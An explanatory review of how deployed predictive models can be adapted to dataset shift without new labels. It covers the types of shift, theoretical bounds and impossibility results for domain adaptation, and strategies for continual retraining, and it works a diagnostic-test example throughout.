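# Adapting Deployed Predictive Models to Changed Data Without New Labels

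## The problem: the data have changed and the outcomes are not yet known

A predictive model uses available information to estimate an outcome that is not yet known. For example, a bank's model estimates the chance of fraud from the details of a card payment, and a hospital's model estimates the chance of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from temperature and blood results. Developers fit such a model to past cases for which they have both the inputs and the outcomes (called "labels"). They then apply it to new cases, assuming that these come from the same mix as the old ones.

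The data a deployed model receives often differ from the data it was trained on. Customers change their habits, laboratories buy new machines, and a model built in one city is used in another. This difference is called *dataset shift*, and it tends to reduce accuracy. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a 2026 review of software for examining tissue, cites a study by Vela and colleagues that found performance declined in 91% of 128 pairings of a model with a dataset. The pairings came from several fields, so the figure does not predict how any one kind of tool will perform.

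The obvious remedy, retraining the model on new cases, has to wait until their outcomes are known. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) notes that a bank may confirm a fraud only after an investigation or a disputed payment, a subscription service learns that a customer has left only after a period of inactivity, and a lender waits months to see a default. The time between a prediction and its outcome is called the *label delay*. During this delay, the model keeps making predictions while its operators see only the inputs.

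The *source data* are the labelled cases the model learned from. The *target setting* is where the model now makes predictions, and where the outcomes come late or never.

### Three ways for the data to change

Write x for the input and y for the outcome. Behind any collection of labelled cases stands a joint distribution P(x, y), which gives the probability of each combination of the two. It splits into factors in two ways:

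P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y)

For a medical test, the left-hand split multiplies how common each test result is, P(x), by the chance of illness given that result, P(y|x). The right-hand split multiplies how common the illness is, P(y), by the chance of each result among the ill and among the healthy, P(x|y). The two products are equal, but both splits are useful because a change in the world may alter only one factor in a split, and a practitioner can then reuse the other factor from the source data. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on software that tracks what students have learned, classifies shifts by which factor changes.

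In *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. Amos Storkey gives the example of a smoking ban in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, the 2009 collection by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. Suppose a model uses recent smoking habits to estimate the risk of lung cancer in five years. The ban changes how many people smoke and how heavily, but someone with given habits has the same risk as before.

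In *label shift*, the proportions of the outcomes, P(y), change while the distribution of inputs for each outcome, P(x|y), stays the same. For example, a mailbox may start to receive twice as much spam, although spam and ordinary mail each look the same as before. A message with ambiguous wording is then more likely to be spam than an identical message was last month, because spam makes up more of the mail.

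In *concept drift*, the relation between input and outcome, P(y|x), changes. *Evidence synthesis, digital scribes, and translational challenges for artificial intelligence in healthcare* describes a US hospital where COVID-19 changed the link between fever and bacterial sepsis. Daily sepsis alerts rose by 43% while true cases fell, and the hospital had to withdraw the algorithm.

These definitions overlap if read strictly, since the spam example also involves a change in P(y|x). It helps to reserve "concept drift" for cases where both P(y|x) and P(x|y) change. The sepsis case fits this definition because fever became a weaker sign of sepsis and also became more common among patients without sepsis.

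The terminology for these shifts is not settled. When Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) surveyed the literature in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, they found that covariate shift was also called "population drift", and that one paper defined it as a change in P(y|x), which other authors hold fixed. Label shift often appears as "prior probability shift" or "target shift". They set aside cases where both factors change together as rare and, at the time, impossible to solve. Opinion has since changed on how rare they are. According to *Drift Happens* (2026), a study of how models age, the kinds of drift rarely occur in isolation, and *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) gives a mathematical treatment of label shift and covariate shift occurring one after the other. The pure cases remain useful because nearly every correction method starts from one of them.

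### What a practitioner has to work with

What anyone can do about a shift depends heavily on what is in the cupboard at prediction time.

A team that built its own model usually still has the labelled source data. A hospital that bought one may have only the trained model, because privacy rules or the vendor's contract prevent it from getting the data. The hospital then cannot use any method that requires the source data.

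Some unlabelled inputs from the target setting are nearly always available. A stored set, such as last month's test results, allows a decent estimate of how the mix of inputs has changed, and a small batch, such as this morning's, allows a rough one. A single case allows almost none, because one high reading cannot show whether high readings have become more common. For that situation, *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) suggests either checking whether the case looks unlike the source data or preferring models whose outputs reflect their own uncertainty. Before deployment there may be no target inputs at all. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a separate problem, domain generalisation, in which the developer tries to build a model that will work well in settings where no data have been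 collected.

*Validation is not enough*, a 2026 study of deployed clinical systems, reports that labels arrive after a delay of hours to months. By then the model may have altered them. If an early warning leads to early treatment and the patient recovers, the record shows a false alarm. Some labels never arrive. Moreno-Torres and colleagues note that a lender learns about default only for the applicants it approved. Still, Storkey, in the book by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, argues that even a few true outcomes from the target setting reveal a lot about the shift, and that in most applications a practitioner who never checked the model in its real environment would be negligent.

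The last type is *proxy data*, labelled cases that stand in for the missing ones. They might come from a similar population, such as patients at a nearby hospital, or record a related outcome that shows up sooner, such as a missed payment instead of a default. The labels, or whole examples, may also be artificial.

The responses fall into three families. Continual retraining refits the model as delayed labels arrive. Fine-tuning on proxy data continues the model's training on labelled cases that resemble the target setting. Unsupervised domain adaptation combines labelled source data with unlabelled target inputs by giving more weight to the source cases most like the target ones, learning features that look alike in both settings, or training the model on its own predictions.

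### One test, one observed change, several answers

A small example shows why this last family needs more than data. A test for an illness reads either high or low. In the source data, 20% of patients are ill, and the test reads high for 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy. Out of 1,000 patients, 160 of the 200 ill patients and 160 of the 800 healthy patients therefore have high readings. That makes 320 high readings, or 32% of the total, and half of them belong to ill patients, so a high reading means a 50% risk of illness. Of the 680 patients with low readings, 40 are ill, a risk of about 6%.

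A new clinic starts using the model. Half of the readings there are high, and nobody yet knows which patients are ill. The problem is to estimate the risk for a patient with a high reading.

Under covariate shift, the risk at each reading stays the same, so a patient with a high reading still has a 50% chance of being ill. The clinic just sees more patients with high readings, and about 28% of all its patients are ill.

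Under label shift, the test behaves as before, so 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy patients still have a high reading. If π is the share of patients who are ill, the share with a high reading is 0.8π + 0.2(1 − π). That share is 0.5, so π = 0.5. Of 1,000 patients, 500 are ill and 500 are healthy. High readings occur in 400 of the ill and 100 of the healthy, so the risk of illness after a high reading is 400 out of 500, or 80%.

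Under concept drift, neither piece carries over, and the readings alone do not determine the risk. Suppose the illness is exactly as common as before and the test still catches 80% of the ill, but it now also reads high for 42.5% of the healthy. There are then 160 + 340 = 500 high readings per 1,000 patients, again 50%, but the risk after a high reading has *fallen* to 32%. Other combinations of these rates would give other figures.

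| | Readings that are high | Patients who are ill | Risk after a high reading | Risk after a low reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source data | 32% | 20% | 50% | 6% |
| New clinic, covariate shift | 50% | 28% | 50% | 6% |
| New clinic, label shift | 50% | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| New clinic, concept drift (one possible case) | 50% | 20% | 32% | 8% |

The differences are large enough to change treatment decisions. From the same data, a clinic that treats anyone whose risk exceeds 60% would treat every patient with a high reading if it assumed label shift, and none of them if it assumed covariate shift. More readings would not show which assumption is right. In *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, Tasche (2023) assumes samples large enough to know the source distribution and the distribution of target inputs perfectly, and the data still cannot distinguish covariate shift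 from label shift. Concept drift is an even harder problem, and *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) concludes that coping with it takes further training, possibly with new labelled examples, because nothing in the original training provides information about the change.

### Where the assumption comes from

So the practitioner needs information from outside the data, and the natural source is knowledge of how the data arise. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) offers a starting rule. It assumes that the mechanism turning a cause into its effect is independent of how common the various causes are, so a change in one gives no reason to expect a change in the other. A model that predicts cancer from smoking predicts an effect from its cause. The mechanism is P(y|x), so covariate shift is the reasonable guess when the inputs change. Label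 shift is the better guess for a diagnostic model that predicts illness from a high reading, because the illness causes the reading and the mechanism is therefore P(x|y).

This is an assumption about nature, and it requires that no hidden factor drives both cause and effect. The direction of causation can also be debatable. Moreno-Torres and colleagues list card fraud as a problem where the inputs determine the outcome, because the user's behaviour decides whether there is fraud. But one could equally say that the outcome determines the inputs, because a thief's use of the card causes the strange purchases.

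Under the rule, label shift is the better assumption for the high/low test, and it fits an epidemic of the illness itself well. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) opens with an example. A pneumonia model trained in August, on data where 0.1% of patients have the disease, flags 5% of patients in January. Pneumonia probably looks the same on an X-ray in both months, but it is more common in January, so a patient with an ambiguous sign such as a cough is at higher risk than the model's old figures imply. An epidemic of a different disease that produces the same sign lowers the risk instead, as COVID-19 did for the sepsis alerts.

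The causal rule can fail when a referral policy changes, because the new policy changes which patients arrive. Suppose family doctors now run the test themselves, and the clinic accepts every patient with a high reading but only 47% of those with low readings. Half of the arriving patients then have high readings. Because selection depends only on the reading, the risk of illness at each reading is unchanged, so this is covariate shift even though illness causes the reading. Moreno-Torres and colleagues state more generally that selection can produce covariate shift when it depends only on the input, and label shift when it depends only on the outcome.

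But knowing that the referral policy changed is not enough to choose how to adapt the model. Somebody also has to find out what the doctors base their referrals on. If they use symptoms that the model never sees, ill patients are more likely to be referred whatever their reading. Suppose the doctors refer every ill patient and a quarter of the healthy ones, and the symptoms are unrelated to the reading among the ill and among the healthy. Half the referred patients are then ill, and the risk after a high reading is 80%.

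A new measuring device points to concept drift. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* lists new batches of reagent and new analysers among the things that shift laboratory data. A machine with a lower cut-off would classify more healthy patients as high, as in the last row of the table. The laboratory can also test this explanation without waiting for outcomes, by running a few hundred samples from the new clinic through both machines. If the old machine reads high for 32% of them, the new machine is the most likely cause of the change. The old machine's readings can also go straight into the old model.

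Leest and colleagues measured how a wrong assumption about why data changed affects estimates of a model's accuracy, using a model that predicts which users of a music-streaming service will cancel. They lowered the users' recorded activity either by including more users who really were less active or by simulating a database fault that set activity to zero for a random half of the records. They then estimated the model's F1 score (an accuracy measure between 0 and 1) without the new labels. Reweighting the old labelled cases, which assumes covariate shift, missed the true score by 0.01 on average when behaviour had changed and by 0.16 after the fault. Optimal transport, which assumes that the records changed but the outcomes did not, missed by 0.41 when behaviour had changed and by 0.05 after the fault. Assuming no change gave errors of 0.12 and 0.09 respectively, so each method improved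 on that estimate only when its own assumption was right.

When both changes occurred at once, the two methods were off by 0.11 and 0.36, while doing nothing was off by only 0.06. This matters because such mixtures may well be the norm. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* conjectures that the sources of shift occur together more often than not, and gives the example of new eligibility rules, which can change the inputs, the share of ill patients and the relation between them at once. At the new clinic, an epidemic and a new analyser could easily arrive in the same winter. By running stored samples through the old machine, the clinic could then tell how many of the extra high readings came from the analyser and how many from the epidemic, and correct for each separately.

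## What unlabelled data can and cannot establish

Suppose the new clinic records readings from a million patients but never learns which of them were ill. Imagine two worlds with the same patients and the same readings, except that everyone who is ill in one world is healthy in the other. Any procedure that uses only the source data and the new readings receives the same information in both worlds, so it produces the same model. A model that is wrong about 20% of the patients in one world is wrong about 80% in the other. The two error rates always add to 100%, so every procedure has an error rate of at least 50% in one of the worlds.

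The same argument applies to any label-free score, an estimate of accuracy that uses no target labels. The score is the same in both worlds, although the true accuracy is 80% in one and 20% in the other. This is true for any number of readings, so collecting more does not help.

A complete reversal is very unlikely for a medical test, but we know that from understanding the test, and the readings are no evidence either way. An assumption such as covariate shift also rules out a reversal, provided that every kind of input in the target setting also occurs in the source data (support overlap). The assumption doesn't help with inputs that the source data lacks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, includes a proof that two target problems can agree on everything in the source data and still differ on inputs outside it. No learner that relies on source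 labels can then guarantee a low error on both.

### A bound on the target error

If the error cannot be measured, a practitioner might at least want an upper limit on it. The best-known limit comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For a model h that gives yes-or-no answers and belongs to some class of models H, such as all linear classifiers, they proved that

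target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½ d + λ

The source error is the share of source cases that h gets wrong. The developer can measure it on labelled cases held back from training.

The divergence, d, measures how different the source and target inputs are by comparing how often pairs of models in H disagree on each. For example, two models might disagree on 10% of the source inputs and 25% of the target inputs, a gap of 15 percentage points. The largest such gap over all pairs of models in H is ½ d.

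The joint error, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single model in H can reach. It is small only if one model in H works well in both settings.

The proof compares h with h\*, the model that reaches this lowest total. If h is wrong about a target case, either h\* is also wrong or the two models disagree, so the target error of h is at most the target error of h\* plus the share of target cases on which they disagree. That share is at most ½ d larger than the share of source cases on which they disagree. The models can disagree on a source case only if at least one of them is wrong, so the share of source disagreements is at most the source error of h plus the source error of h\*. Combining these inequalities gives the bound, because the source and target errors of h\* sum to λ.

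Unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate the divergence. Ben-David and colleagues mix source and target inputs in equal numbers and train a classifier to tell which setting each input came from. The divergence is near 0 if the classifier does no better than guessing, and reaches its maximum of 2 if the classifier is always right. At the clinic, the best guess is that high readings come from the new setting and low readings from the old. This is wrong for 32% of the source readings and 50% of the target readings, an average of 41%. The divergence is therefore d = 2(1 − 2 × 0.41) = 0.36, so ½ d is 18 percentage points.

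There is no such method for λ, because estimating it requires the target error of h\*, which requires target labels. Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough target labels would not need to adapt a source model.

The clinic example shows how much this missing number matters. Suppose the model calls a patient ill whenever the reading is high, and is wrong for 20% of source patients. Suppose also that H contains all four possible rules (ill if high, ill if low, everyone ill, everyone healthy).

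| What happened at the new clinic | Source error + ½ d | λ | Bound | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 38% | 48% | 86% | 28% |
| Label shift | 38% | 40% | 78% | 20% |
| Concept drift (the earlier case) | 38% | 40% | 78% | 38% |
| Label shift, then every outcome reversed | 38% | 70% | 108% | 80% |

The part that the clinic can compute is the same in every row. The bound is also very loose, and it is useless in the last row, where it exceeds 100%. It is loose partly because λ counts errors that no model could avoid, since the test itself is imperfect. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, gave an alternative bound that counts such errors fewer times. For the clinic under label shift, it is 38%, compared with 78% for the bound above. But it includes the error of the best target model, so computing it also requires target labels.

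Even a loose bound can help to compare settings. Ben-David and colleagues tested theirs on Amazon reviews of clothes, books, DVDs, kitchenware and electronics, using models that predict whether a review is positive. The easier it was for a classifier to tell two product types apart, the more errors a model made when trained on one and tested on the other. They ignored λ, reasoning that words of praise and complaint mean much the same for any product. That assumption about language is reasonable, but it did not come from the unlabelled reviews. They also warned that the classifier gives only a lower limit on d. A better classifier might find a larger difference, so a low estimate is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

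### Which assumptions are enough

The bound is small when the source error, the divergence and λ are all small. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) examines three assumptions: that the inputs are similar (small divergence), that one model in the class does well in both settings (small λ), and covariate shift. Similar inputs and a small λ are together enough for source-only training to work. The paper proves that covariate shift combined with only one of the other two is not enough for any algorithm.

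Similar inputs and covariate shift are not enough, even together. Suppose a test gives whole-number scores, and the old clinic's machine produces only odd numbers while the new clinic's produces only even ones, both spread evenly over the same range. The models are cut-off rules, which call a patient ill on one side of some score. Any such rule flags almost the same share of patients at both clinics, so the divergence is tiny. If every patient in the old clinic's data was healthy, everyone at the new clinic might be healthy or everyone might be ill. Covariate shift holds in both cases, because no score occurs at both clinics to contradict it. These are the two worlds again, with λ near 0 in the first and near 1 in the second.

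A different construction shows why a small λ and covariate shift are not enough. Suppose scores in the source data are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and every patient is ill except those between 0.85 and 0.95. The models are again cut-off rules, which here classify patients below the cut-off as ill. The best cut-off is 0.85, which is wrong only about the top 5% of patients. At the new clinic, everyone scores above 0.95, so the source-only model classifies them all as healthy. Importance weights count source cases more heavily the more common they are in the target setting, so a model trained with them learns only from source patients above 0.95 and classifies everyone as ill. Reweighting therefore cuts the error from 100% to 0% if the new patients are ill, but raises it from 0% to 100% if they are healthy. λ is at most 10% in both cases, and the proof uses odd and even scores above 0.95 to make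 both consistent with covariate shift.

Like the odd and even numbers, the old and new data in real applications often have no inputs in common. No two X-rays match pixel for pixel, and two patients rarely share every laboratory value. Covariate shift requires equal risk only for *identical* inputs, so on such data it puts almost no constraint on the new labels. It becomes useful when combined with the assumption that similar inputs have similar outcomes.

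### How much data overlap requires

One response is to demand generous overlap, so that every target input is also reasonably common in the source. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, showed that this can still require an enormous amount of data. Their theorem, as stated in Ben-David (2012), *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, grants the learner a lot. Covariate shift holds, every input is at least half as common in the source as in the target, and the learner knows a very simple class of models that includes a perfect one for the target. For some such classes, though, no algorithm can reach error ε with a failure probability of δ unless the source and target samples together contain at least

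√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) × N)

cases, where N is the number of possible inputs. With 40 yes-or-no features, N is about a trillion, and an error of 10% with a failure probability of 10% takes about 800,000 cases. With 60 features it takes over 800 million. The square root is the same one as in the birthday problem. The learner can connect a target input to a source label only when the same input turns up in both samples, and such coincidences are rare until the samples reach about √N.

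In the same work, Ben-David and Urner also found settings where nearly this amount of data is enough and most of it can be unlabelled target inputs. Adaptation then needs only as many labelled source cases as ordinary learning does. So unlabelled data provably help in these settings, given strong assumptions about overlap and labels.

Unlabelled target data are sometimes unnecessary. If covariate shift holds and every input is at least half as common in the source as in the target, the target error is at most twice the source error. A model with a source error of 1% then has a target error of at most 2%. The bound is less useful when outcomes are hard to predict, because a source error of 30% only limits the target error to 60%.

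Unlabelled inputs also help when the clinic needs a simple model but the true pattern is complicated. Several simple rules may then be equally accurate on the source data, each failing for a different group of patients, and the target inputs show which groups the new clinic sees. Ben-David describes a procedure that gives each target input the label of the most similar source case, then trains the simple model on those labels. He gives an error guarantee for the labelling step, provided that labels rarely change between similar inputs and the source is not too sparse where the target is dense. The guarantee requires many more source cases as the number of features grows. With ten features, halving the part of the error due to limited data takes 2,048 times as many.

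### Learners that may refuse

All these results concern a learner that has to return a model whatever the data look like. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, let it refuse instead. The learner receives labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs, and either returns a model or rejects. It must meet two conditions with high probability:

- *Soundness*: if it returns a model, that model's target error is at most ε.
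- *Completeness*: if the target inputs have the same distribution as the source inputs, it returns a model.

Without completeness, a learner could satisfy the definition by always refusing.

A cut-off rule shows how such a test can work. Suppose a patient is ill exactly when a blood value exceeds some cut-off, which is the same in both settings. In the source data, everyone above 5.1 is ill and everyone below 4.9 is healthy, so the true cut-off lies between these values. The learner counts the new patients with values in this gap. If they are 0.5% of the total, a model with a cut-off of 5.0 is wrong about at most 0.5% of the new patients, so the learner returns it. If they are 30%, it returns no model. Klivans and colleagues extend this idea to linear classifiers with many features. For decision trees and some other models, they use a different test, which compares averages of the features,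 of their squares and of their products between the two settings and rejects if any differ too much.

This approach also avoids calculating the divergence exactly, which takes exponential time with known methods even for linear classifiers. *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) gave the first provably efficient tests for a version of the divergence that concerns only the model being returned, and *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to neural networks. The guarantees from 2023 place no conditions on the target inputs, but they require the source inputs to follow a known mathematical form, such as a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, which hospital records rarely do. For some kinds of model, learning with the ability to refuse also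 takes far more data or computation than ordinary learning.

The soundness guarantee above assumes that some model in the class is perfect in both settings. When none is, Klivans and colleagues guarantee only that the error is at most a constant times λ, plus ε, and they prove that no learner can avoid this dependence on λ. Suppose concept drift reverses every outcome while the inputs stay exactly the same. Completeness then requires the learner to return a model, and a model that was perfect on the source data will be wrong about every new patient, which the guarantee permits because λ is now 100%.

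### Removing one term from the bound

If a learner does accept, the standard guarantee limits its error to the sum of λ, ε and the lowest source error in the class. If the two settings are identical and the best model in the class is wrong in about 10% of cases, λ is about 20%, because it counts the same errors in both settings. The guarantee then allows an error of about 30%, although ordinary learning would get close to 10%.

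*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) shows how to remove the source-error term, which lowers the guarantee in the example to about 20%. For every rival f in the class, the method takes the share of target inputs on which the model h and f disagree and subtracts the source error of f. The largest result is the *shift multiaccuracy error* of h. Computing it requires no target labels, so a learner can try to minimise it directly.

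This works because one of the rivals is h\*, the model that achieves the joint error λ. The target error of h is at most the target error of h\* plus the share of target inputs on which the two models disagree. That share is at most the source error of h\* plus the shift multiaccuracy error, so the target error of h is at most λ plus the shift multiaccuracy error. Stavropoulos also proves that this is the best possible limit of its kind, because for some labelling of the target inputs the target error exceeds λ by essentially the shift multiaccuracy error.

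At the clinic, the original rule, "ill if high", disagrees with the rule "everyone healthy" about 50% of the new patients. "Everyone healthy" has a source error of 20%, so the original rule's shift multiaccuracy error is 30%. A model that tosses a coin for each patient with a high reading, and calls the rest healthy, disagrees with each rule about only 25% of patients, so its shift multiaccuracy error is 5%. Under label shift, where λ is 40%, the coin-tossing model is guaranteed an error of at most 45%, compared with 70% for the original rule. But its actual error is 35%, and the original rule's is 20%. Tossing the coin protects against cases like the reversed one, where it lowers the error from 80% to 65%, but a clinic with good reason to believe in label shift should keep the original rule.

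λ remains in the new bound, and Stavropoulos points out a trap in trying to shrink only the other terms. Reweighting the source data can make the source error and the divergence look better while increasing λ by any amount, and nobody would see it happen. Methods that learn aligned features carry a similar risk.

### When the worst case is too pessimistic

These theorems cover every possible labelling of the target inputs, including absurd ones. Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, argue that this gives too much weight to hard but rare cases. They assign a probability to each combination of source inputs, target inputs and labelling rule, and study the average error under covariate shift. The best learner then gives each target input its most probable label given the data, and the remaining uncertainty about the target labels sets a minimum error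 for any learner. Similar averaging makes the two-worlds argument much less alarming. If the reversed world has a probability of 1%, a model that has a 20% error in the ordinary world and an 80% error in the reversed one has an average error of 20.6%.

The probabilities still have to come from knowledge of how the data arise. That knowledge is probably good enough in many applications, as it was for the product reviews, but it is much less reliable when nobody knows why the inputs changed.

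Unlabelled data can sometimes show that an assumption is false. Under label shift, the share of high readings at the clinic must lie between 20% (if nobody is ill) and 80% (if everybody is). If 90% of readings are high, the change cannot be pure label shift, but a share of 50%, as in the original example, rules nothing out.

A small number of true outcomes can help distinguish covariate shift from label shift, even when a million unlabelled readings cannot. Suppose the clinic follows up 20 randomly chosen patients with high readings. On average, 10 will be ill under covariate shift and 16 under label shift. If these are the only two possibilities and the clinic chooses label shift when at least 14 are ill, it will be right more than 90% of the time in either case.

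## Continual retraining as late labels arrive

The clinic with too many high readings could not tell from the readings alone what had changed. If it waits, it will learn which patients were ill and can then refit the model on its own cases. No other family of methods learns a changed P(y|x) from the target setting itself. But a retrained model always learns from old cases, and whether retraining works depends largely on how old they are.

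### The loop

A team that retrains continually repeats six steps:

1. Log every input exactly as the model received it, with the prediction and the time.
2. Attach the outcome to the logged case when it arrives.
3. Choose the labelled cases to train on, usually a window of the most recent ones.
4. Fit a new model on them, or update the old one.
5. Compare the new model with the current one on recent labelled cases that neither has trained on.
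6. Put the better model into service and keep the other in case it has to come back.

The first step is easy to get wrong because databases overwrite old values. A patient's record may contain results from tests that doctors ordered after the prediction, and a model trained on that record relies on information it will not have when it makes predictions.

The predictions must also come from the log. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026), a study of data streams with rare outcomes, keeps a queue of cases awaiting labels and scores each one by the prediction the model made when the case arrived. A later model might do better on the same case because it has learned from labels that arrived since, so scoring its predictions could overstate the accuracy that users got. New predictions for waiting cases can still be useful. For example, a bank can run last week's payments through this week's model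 and investigate any that now look suspicious.

### Which labels are usable

Suppose cases arrive one per time step and every outcome takes L steps to arrive. At time t, the labelled history then ends at case t − L, and the most recent L inputs have no outcomes. *DT-GOL* (2026), a method for learning from delayed labels, sets up the problem this way. If the team trains on a window of the last W labelled cases, its training set is

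{(x_i, y_i) : t − L − W < i ≤ t − L}

If labels arrive after a delay L, even a model that updates as soon as each label arrives must make predictions at time t using labeled data only up to time t − L.

Real delays vary, often with the outcome. Suppose 1% of card payments are fraudulent, and customers dispute half of the frauds within ten days and the rest within sixty. A bank that counts every undisputed payment as genuine will find a fraud rate of 0.5% among payments that are ten days old, so its model will underestimate recent fraud. If the bank uses only confirmed outcomes, and confirms a payment as genuine after sixty days without a dispute, every labeled payment less than sixty days old will be a fraud. Waiting sixty days for all payments avoids both errors but makes the training data older.

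Some labels also change after they arrive. *SEED* (2026) presents a malware detector whose labels combine the verdicts of many antivirus programs. These labels can take weeks to several months to settle. The paper tests holding new samples back for 1, 3 and 11 months before adding them to the store of examples for retraining.

### How old the training data are

The average age of the training data, over the time that a model is in service, is

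label delay + deployment time + ½ × retraining interval + ½ × window

Take outcomes that arrive after 30 days, a week of validation before each new model goes live, monthly retraining and a 90-day window. On the day of training, the newest labelled case is 30 days old and the oldest is 120 days old, so the average is 75. It reaches 82 by the time the model goes into service and 112 by the time the next model replaces it. The average over that month is

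30 + 7 + 15 + 45 = 97 days

Retraining daily instead of monthly would reduce the average lag by about two weeks, and cutting the window to 30 days would reduce it by a month. But the label delay and validation together take 37 days, so the average lag can't fall below that with any schedule or window.

If the relation between input and outcome changes at a steady pace, the model's error from staleness is roughly that pace multiplied by the age of its training data. For example, if the risk of illness after a high reading rises by 1 percentage point a month, a model trained on 97-day-old data underestimates that risk by about 3 points. Many clinics could tolerate an error of that size, but few could if the risk rose by 10 points a month and the error reached about 30 points.

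So retraining relies on change being slow compared with the age of the data, on outcomes arriving, and on the labelled cases being representative of future ones. But nobody has to know whether the change is covariate shift, label shift or concept drift, because the new cases show the new risk directly. In the earlier example of concept drift, the risk after a high reading fell from 50% to 32%. Reweighting the old cases by their readings could not have produced the 32%, because half of the old patients with high readings were ill, and giving them all more or less weight does not change that proportion.

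After a sudden change, though, retraining doesn't help with the first cases. Suppose the change at the clinic happens overnight, on a day when the team retrains, and the number of patients stays steady.

| Day of retraining | In service from | Share of the window after the change | Learned risk after a high reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Day 37 | None | 50% |
| 60 | Day 67 | One third | 42% |
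| 90 | Day 97 | Two thirds | 36% |
| 120 | Day 127 | All | 32% |

The clinic uses the old figure for 67 days and gets the right one only after four months. If the team knows the date of the change, it can drop the older cases on day 60 and deploy an estimate close to 32% on day 67, based on a third as much data.

### Short and long windows

Using less data makes an estimate noisier. Suppose a clinic sees ten patients a day, 32% of them with high readings. A 90-day window holds about 288 high readings, which gives the estimated risk a standard error of about 3 percentage points. A 30-day window holds 96, which raises the standard error to about 5 points.

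The better window length depends on how fast the risk changes. If the risk moves by 1 point a month, the typical (root-mean-square) error from staleness and noise combined is 4.4 points with the long window and 5.6 with the short one. If it moves by 3 points a month, the errors are 10.1 and 8.4 points, so the short window is better. A model with hundreds of inputs has far more to estimate than a single risk, which favours longer windows.

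A short training window also excludes older conditions that may return. A model trained in November on cases from July to September has no winter cases to learn from, even if the hospital has ten years of records. Teams can keep a sample of older cases in the training set, as *SEED* does with its store of examples, or start from the old model and make small updates. Both methods help when old conditions return, but they slow learning when the old relation has permanently changed.

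### When retraining is worth its cost

Retraining takes computation and staff time, and the new model might be worse than the one it replaces. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) defines a ratio α, the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction wrong for one period. If a retraining costs as much as 1,000 errors and the model makes 10,000 predictions a month, α is 0.1. The new model then has to cut the error rate by more than 10 percentage points to recover the cost of retraining within a month, or by more than 2.5 points if the improvement lasts four months.

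Their method uses a simple regression on a few earlier periods to forecast the accuracy of both the current model and models not yet trained. It retrains if a pessimistic estimate of total future cost (the 95th percentile) is lower with retraining than without. Across a range of α values, it had a lower combined cost of errors and retraining than every competing method on six of seven datasets, and was a close second on flight delays.

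On a dataset of electricity prices in New South Wales, the forecasting method retrained 2.5 times on average when α was 0.1 and almost never when α was 0.9. A standard drift detector triggered one retraining on average in both cases, because its rule ignores the cost of retraining. When α was 0.1, the best schedule in hindsight retrained 5.6 times and reached 83% accuracy, compared with 75% for the forecasting method.

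### Schedules, triggers and incremental updates

Most teams use simpler rules. A fixed schedule retrains the model every week or month. An error trigger retrains it when the recent error rate exceeds a threshold, and a drift trigger retrains it when a statistical test finds that the errors or the inputs have changed. Incremental updating instead takes a small training step on each labelled case as it arrives.

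*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared these options in 3,933 simulated runs. The runs used an artificial stream of 10,000 cases and two streams of 50,000 cases from real records, one of network traffic with intrusions and one of loans. The relation between inputs and outcomes changed abruptly, gradually or back and forth. Each policy could retrain at most 5, 10 or 20 times per stream, and each new model entered service after a delay for training and deployment. The table gives the average accuracy after the change, with and without incremental updates between retrainings.

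| | Fixed schedule | Error trigger | Drift trigger | Never retrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data, with updates | 77.1% | 77.2% | 77.2% | 77.4% |
| Network intrusions, with updates | 95.7% | 96.2% | 96.1% | 96.0% |
| Loan defaults, with updates | 70.2% | 71.3% | 70.4% | 71.5% |
| Artificial data, no updates | 65.8% | 61.1% | 58.1% | 50.5% |
| Network intrusions, no updates | 84.4% | 75.8% | 71.2% | 28.7% |
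| Loan defaults, no updates | 70.4% | 66.7% | 69.2% | 48.9% |

With incremental updates, the retraining policy made almost no difference, because the model had already adapted before each full retraining. On the loan data, retraining on a schedule was slightly worse than never retraining. Dasari attributes this to forgetting, since each full retraining used only a small store of recent cases.

Without updates, the fixed schedule did best on all three datasets. On the artificial data, it beat the error trigger by 9 points after an abrupt change and by 10 after a gradual one. The triggers did better only when the relation switched back and forth, and by a margin small enough to be chance.

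The error trigger did badly because it reacted to noise. When deployment was fast, it used an average of 11.7 retrainings before the abrupt change and none after it. Slower deployment raised its accuracy from 49% to 72%, because no retraining could start while another was in progress, which left part of the budget for later. When the change was gradual, the drift trigger retrained too little, using only 30% of its budget. It responds to a sharp difference between earlier and later errors, which a gradual change rarely produces.

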